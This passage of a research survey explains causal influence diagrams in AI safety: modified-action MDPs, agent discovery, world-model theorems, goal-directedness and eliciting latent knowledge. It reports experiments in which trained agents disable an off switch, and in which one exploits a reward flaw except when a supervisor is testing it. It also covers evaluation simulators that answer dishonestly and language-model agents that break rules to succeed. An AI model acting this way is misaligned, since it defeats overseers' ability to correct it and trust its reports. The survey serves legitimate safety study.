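| virtual policy value | one drawn from the policy | virtual Sarsa | the MDP without modifications |
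| empirical policy value | the one that actually happened | empirical Sarsa | neither |

Four propositions establish the last column. The two about the unmodified MDP have short proofs because $P_A$ does not appear in the equations for those objectives. When a supervisor blocks an action, Q-learning updates its estimate for the action that happened instead, so blocking an action never lowers the estimate for that action. The fourth proposition shows that empirical Sarsa's objective correctly values what happens after the current action, including any modifications, but the agent chooses the current action as if it could not be modified.

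Langlois and Everitt also prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to these policies, provided that every action keeps occurring in every state and virtual Sarsa gradually stops exploring. This explains how an algorithm can be safely interruptible without being changed. Orseau and Armstrong showed earlier that Q-learning ignores temporary interruptions but ordinary Sarsa does not. The newer result covers any modification that depends on the policy.

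Empirical Sarsa may have no policy to converge to. In one example, action 1 is worth 2, action 2 is worth −2, and action 3 earns 1 and lets the agent choose again, with $\gamma = 0.9$. If the policy always chooses action 3, the environment substitutes action 2. An agent that always chooses action 1 will value action 3 at $1 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.8$ and switch to it. Once it always chooses action 3, it will value that action at $1 - 0.9 \times 2 = -0.8$ and switch back. A policy that mixes actions 1 and 3 isn't stable either, because action 3 then always has the higher value.

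### One environment, three diagrams

To compare the objectives, Langlois and Everitt draw the choice of a whole policy as a single decision node. They add a chance node for $P_A$, with an information link to the policy. The link means that training under different modifications can produce different policies, which doesn't require the algorithm to observe $P_A$ directly.

An agent could respond to modifications in two ways. It could steer towards states where they matter less, for example by disabling its off switch. Langlois and Everitt call this an adversarial state incentive. Or it could shape its policy to avoid triggering modifications, for example by looking harmless to an overseer who inspects it. They call this an adversarial policy incentive.

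| Objective | Arrows from $P_A$ to actions | State incentive possible? | Policy incentive possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| reward maximisation | to every action | yes | yes |
| Bellman optimality, virtual policy value | none | no | no |
| empirical policy value | to every action after the current one | yes | no |

The graphical test is whether two directed paths lead from $P_A$ to the same reward, one through the policy and one that bypasses it. If the paths meet before the one through the policy reaches a state, a policy incentive is possible. If they meet at a state or later, a state incentive is possible. With Bellman optimality, no path bypasses the policy, so the agent has no reason to respond to modifications.

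Agents trained in the same environment on the same rewards can have any of these diagrams. Each diagram describes the causal structure that the agent's learning algorithm optimises, which may differ from the structure that generates its data. Even a modeller who knew everything about the environment would need to know the learning algorithm to choose a diagram.

### The experiments

Langlois and Everitt built an environment in which an agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. It gets the opposite of its choice 10% of the time. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward function earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. When the agent reaches reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a reward of −3.

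They trained each algorithm 100 times for ten million steps, and each produced the same policy every time. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the environment.

| Algorithm | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits | tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit | 0.6 |
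| evolution strategies | reality | completes the task | exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and completed the task in both places would average 1.8. Q-learning started with this policy only because of how the program broke ties, and then learned one with much less reward. Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which cheats except when the supervisor is testing it. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable because their failures show the supervisor that the reward function is flawed.

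They also used two gridworlds that Jan Leike and colleagues published in 2017. In one, a supervisor stops the agent at a certain square half the time, unless the agent has pressed a button that disables its off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky on the direct route gives a small reward, but once the agent drinks it, random actions replace the agent's own 90% of the time.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
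|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | no | yes |
| empirical Sarsa, evolution strategies | yes | no |

No algorithm does what a designer would want in both cases, because each either accounts for later modifications or does not. The designer can solve this by having the program record the action that the agent chose and treat the random replacement as part of how the world responds. Q-learning then learns to avoid the whisky. This works only when the modification depends on nothing but the current state and the chosen action.

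Leike and colleagues had seen the same difference between Q-learning and Sarsa, and suggested that it arose because Q-learning is off-policy and Sarsa is on-policy. An on-policy algorithm learns the value of the policy it is following, while an off-policy algorithm learns the value of a different one. The newer results contradict this explanation. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy but behaves like Q-learning, and in the simulation task two other on-policy algorithms, empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies, behaved differently from each other. The difference depends on the objective that each algorithm satisfies in the long run.

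The theory doesn't yet cover every common algorithm. In another test, an agent chose among three options worth 1, 0 and −1, and the environment favoured whichever options the agent's policy made unlikely. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the best option and averaged −0.46. Evolution strategies learned to choose the worst option most often and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE, an early policy gradient method, averaged −0.54 with a policy unlike any of the others, and Langlois and Everitt left its behaviour to future work. This gap matters because developers commonly train language models with policy gradient methods.

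### Finding the decisions by experiment

A modeller also has to decide which nodes are decisions and which are utilities. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose to settle this by experiment. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent because it would set different prices if its customers cared more about price. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, since it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

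The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it slips the other way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right gives the mouse a $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$ chance of getting the cheese, and going left gives it a 0.3 chance.

The ordinary diagram is decision → position → utility. Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism node for each variable. This node contains the rule that produces the variable from its parents. The position's mechanism contains the chance of slipping, the utility's mechanism contains the chance that the cheese is on the right, and the decision's mechanism is the mouse's decision rule. If the cheese is usually on the left, or if the mouse slips three quarters of the time, its best choice changes to left. Arrows therefore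 run from the other two mechanisms to the decision rule.

The discovery procedure works as follows.

1. Fix every node except one by intervention, change one of the fixed nodes, and check whether the free node responds. If it does, draw an arrow. Repeat this for every pair of nodes, including the mechanisms.
2. For each arrow between two mechanisms, stop the variable at the tail from affecting anything else. If the arrow remains, the agent cares about that variable for its own sake.
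3. Now stop the variable at the head from affecting anything else. If the arrow disappears, that variable was adapting because of its effects.
4. If an arrow passes both tests, mark the variable at its tail as a utility and the one at its head as a decision.

The arrow from the cheese's mechanism passes both tests. The arrow from the slipping mechanism fails step 2, because a mouse whose position has no effect on getting cheese has no reason to care about slipping. Position is therefore only a means to getting cheese. If the modeller had left out the cheese, the same procedure would have labelled position as the utility, so the labels depend on which variables the modeller includes.

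For this procedure, the experimenter must be able to replace every mechanism with any deterministic rule, and the agent must have a chance to learn about each replacement, for example by repeating the task many times. Moving the cheese once, after the mouse has settled into its habits, is not enough. The proof that the procedure finds the right diagram also assumes that agents always choose optimally, break ties consistently, and are the only things that adapt. Such experiments may be easy to run in a simulation, but a company can't rewrite how its users form opinions. Kenton and colleagues also use the procedure as a thought experiment to check diagrams that people have already drawn.

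By this definition, most trained reinforcement-learning policies are not agents, because they are frozen after training and won't adapt if their actions start to have different effects. The system that includes the training process is an agent, because training would have produced a different policy if the actions had had different effects. A thermostat is likewise not an agent by itself, but it is one together with its designers, who would have built it differently if the heater cooled the room. A diagram with a decision node and a utility node may therefore describe the training process better than the policy it produces.

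### Corrected diagrams, and one that goes wrong

Paul Christiano had questioned whether causal influence diagrams handle actor-critic systems, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic estimates the reward for each action, and the actor takes the action the critic rates highest. The action changes the state, which determines the reward. The critic's objective is to make its estimate match that reward. In an apparently reasonable diagram with the critic as the only agent, neither the state nor the reward lies on a path from the critic's decision to its utility. The path rule would imply that the system has no reason to influence either, even though the system as a whole tries to get reward.

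The procedure finds two agents. The critic adapts when the state responds differently to actions, because its estimates would otherwise be wrong. The actor adapts to how the critic's advice determines its score, so it is also an agent, with that score as its utility. The single-agent tests don't apply to this diagram, and Kenton and colleagues write that a suitable concept for several agents still has to be developed. They also give a coarser diagram that treats the whole system as one agent pursuing reward, where the path rule gives the expected incentive to influence the state.

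The correction to *Agent Incentives* is less clear-cut. Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding a recommender for predicted clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change its users' opinions. If the prediction model is learned from past click data, a change in how users respond to posts will change the predictions, and hence the recommender's policy. The added graph then has a path from the mechanism of users' later opinions, through the mechanism of the utility, to the recommender's decision rule. The ordinary diagram is the same whether or not this path exists. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the graphical tests are reliable only if no mechanism except a decision rule has an incoming arrow.

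They also redraw the MAMDP diagram, whose link from $P_A$ to the policy could suggest that the agent sees the modification when it acts. In their version, the agent sees only the state at each decision, and an arrow between mechanisms shows the modification's effect on the policy.

The procedure fails on assistance games because it groups decisions into agents by the utility they serve, and the human and the robot have the same one. It therefore assigns all their decisions to a single agent. The 2016 reduction to a POMDP also replaced the two players with one coordinator, but it did so deliberately, to solve the game. Here the merger is a mistake, which Kenton and colleagues hope to fix by considering what each player remembers.

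### What a capable agent must know

Another way to connect a diagram with a trained system is to ask what the system must know to perform well. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) that any agent that performs well enough under a wide range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. The result doesn't depend on the agent's architecture or training method.

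*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) restates the theorem's assumptions: there is one decision and one utility, the decision affects nothing except the utility, and no single policy is best under every distribution of the chance variables. The theorem holds for almost all diagrams that meet these conditions. As the agent's performance approaches the best possible, the errors in its model shrink in proportion to the remaining gap. In 2025, Matteo Ceriscioli and Karthika Mohan partly extended the theorem to decisions that affect the environment.

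The oil problem helps show why this works. With the original probabilities, drilling without a test is worth 20. If an outside event makes the site dry with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise changes nothing, drilling is worth $(1-\lambda) \times 20 - 70\lambda$, which is positive only when $\lambda$ is below 2/9. An observer who knows the payoffs and sees the driller stop drilling once $\lambda$ reaches 2/9 can work out that the driller had valued the site at 20. Other changes would reveal the individual probabilities.

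Influence diagrams suit this result because the changes are interventions on particular variables. If someone tampers with the seismic equipment so that it always shows a closed pattern, the oil is unaffected and the driller should ignore the test. If the amount of oil changes, the patterns change too, and the driller should still use them. To respond correctly in both cases, the driller has to know that the oil causes the pattern, not just that the two are correlated.

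Richens, David Abel and colleagues proved a related result for MDPs in *General agents contain world models* (2025). This time the environment stays the same and the goals vary. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, and that the agent can see the current state and get from any state to any other. They also assume that the agent accepts goals that take many steps and achieves them nearly as often as possible. An observer can then approximate the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices.

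For example, an agent might have a 0.6 probability of opening a door on each attempt. We ask it to choose between two goals for the next ten attempts, opening the door at most $k$ times or opening it more than $k$ times. A capable agent will pick "more than $k$" for $k$ up to 5 and "at most $k$" from $k=6$, so we can infer from its choices that the probability is near 0.6. With 100 attempts, the estimate would be much more precise.

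| | 2024 result | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|
| formalism | causal influence diagram | MDP without a fixed reward |
| what the agent must adapt to | changes to the environment | new goals |
| what its behaviour reveals | the causal model of the chance variables | the transition probabilities |

An MDP is enough for the newer result because the goals concern sequences of states, and the transition function determines how likely each sequence is. But a transition function doesn't show what would happen if someone changed only one part of a state. *General agents contain world models* suggests that adapting to new environments may require more causal knowledge than adapting to new tasks. It also proves that an optimal agent looking only one step ahead doesn't need to learn any of the transition probabilities.

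### Measuring what an agent wants

The 2024 theorem takes the agent's utility function as given. When we don't know a system's goal, we can try to infer it from behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, scores a system by how much better we can predict its actions if we assume it pursues a particular goal than if we assume it acts at random. Friedl and colleagues note that the paper uses causal influence diagrams in which the utility function is unknown.

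For a system with one decision between two options, the score for a utility function $U$ is

$$\max_{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{d \sim \pi}\left[\log_2 \frac{\pi_\beta(d)}{1/2}\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the system's actual policy and $\pi_\beta$ is a Boltzmann-rational policy for $U$. A mouse that always goes right scores 1 bit for wanting cheese. One that goes right 80% of the time scores about 0.28 bits, and one that chooses at random scores 0.

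This measure gives a degree of goal-directedness, whereas Kenton and colleagues' procedure gives only a yes or no. It can also work with observed behaviour alone. But a clockwork mouse that always runs to the right would also score 1 bit in this environment, although it would not turn round if someone moved the cheese. We have to compare the two mice in more than one environment to tell them apart. Kenton and colleagues make the same objection to an earlier definition of agents, which is based on how well an objective compresses a description of the system's behaviour.

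### Eliciting latent knowledge

Goals that agree in every training environment can lead to different behaviour later. Friedl and colleagues use this to study eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of training a capable AI system to report honestly what it believes, including about things its developers cannot check. Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem in 2021.

The definition of honesty needs two models, one of the real environment and one, $\mathcal{M}^A$, of the environment as the agent believes it to be. An honest answer to a question about $Y$ is a value that the agent considers most likely given its observations $\mathrm{pa}^D$:

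$$y \in \arg\max_{\hat y}\; P_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = \hat y \mid \mathrm{pa}^D).$$

A truthful answer is a correct one. A football referee who trusts linesmen with 99% accuracy will sometimes be honest but wrong. So will a referee who wrongly believes that perfect linesmen have taken bribes. Friedl and colleagues use the 2024 theorem to show that, under its assumptions, honest and truthful answers are the same for an agent that is capable enough and has enough information. Rewarding truthful answers therefore looks like a promising way to train an honest agent.

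In practice, the reward comes from an evaluator. In one of the paper's examples, a system is trained on a human engineer's verdicts to label code as correct or incorrect. The verdicts may all be right in training, even though the engineer would miss a subtle bug in harder code. The system could learn to say whether code is correct, or to say what the engineer would think. Friedl and colleagues call a system that does the second an evaluation simulator.

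They prove in three steps that training may produce an evaluation simulator if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere.

1. In training, the true answer and the evaluator's answer are always the same, so the same policies are best for an agent that wants to tell the truth and for one that wants to match the evaluator.
2. An agent that always tries to match the evaluator therefore performs perfectly in training.
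3. A training method that has no preference between agents that perform perfectly may produce this one, which gives the wrong answer when the evaluator would.

None of these steps uses the direction of a causal arrow. We can write the same argument with POMDPs in which the hidden state contains the code's correctness and the engineer's verdict, the observation is the code, and the action is the label. One reward function compares the label with the code's correctness, and another compares it with the verdict. If the two reward functions agree in every training POMDP, the same policies are best for both. The diagram still makes the set-up easier to read, because it has separate nodes for correctness and verdict and shows what the evaluator can see.

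A companion theorem does use causal assumptions. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, then every fully capable agent is a dishonest evaluation simulator. The agent gives the evaluator's answer because that maximises reward. To show that this is dishonest, Friedl and colleagues also have to show that the agent doesn't believe the answer, which they do using the 2024 theorem. In a POMDP, we could reach the same conclusion by assuming that the agent's belief state is correct, but we would then be assuming what the causal theorem proves.

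Despite its name, the impossibility result shows only that training may produce an evaluation simulator, not that it probably will. It also depends heavily on the assumption that the training method does not favour any perfect performer over another. The theorem would not cover a method that examined the system's internal representations, or that favoured honest systems for some other reason. Developers cannot tell two agents apart by their behaviour in training, much as the agent in the 2017 result on corrupted rewards could not tell two environments apart by the rewards it observed.

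### Language models

MONA's experiments, described earlier, used language models to test a prediction from a causal influence diagram, but only in two-step tasks. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) tests a related idea without relying on training. It gives language-model agents realistic tasks in which breaking a rule would help them succeed, with prompts that do little to encourage it. Violations were rare overall. Making the rule-breaking shortcut more useful or indispensable increased them more than raising the stakes or adding existential framing did.

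This is roughly what the path rule would predict. A shortcut that the task requires lies on the path from the agent's actions to success, whereas more dramatic wording need not add a path. The paper concludes that the results support the idea that instrumental incentives partly cause the violations, but it reports no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users.

A language model's utility node is harder to fill in. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) compares seven models' preferences with the quality of their work. Each model does the same task twice, such as writing an essay or translating a text from Chinese. The two prompts differ only in the stated consequences of success, for example whose lives the work will save. Judges who don't know the consequences then choose the better piece of work.

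The paper reports a gap between the models' preferences and their behaviour, so a diagram that used those preferences as the utility would poorly predict how hard the models work. Like the test in *Discovering Agents*, the experiment changes what an action leads to and checks whether behaviour adapts. But it covers only a few writing tasks, and a model might respond more to consequences when it can choose between different actions than when it can only write a better or worse essay.

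*Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) gives the diagram to the language model to help it notice risks in what it is about to do. This could make an agent safer even if the diagram doesn't describe the agent's own objective, because the model uses the diagram to reason about the task.
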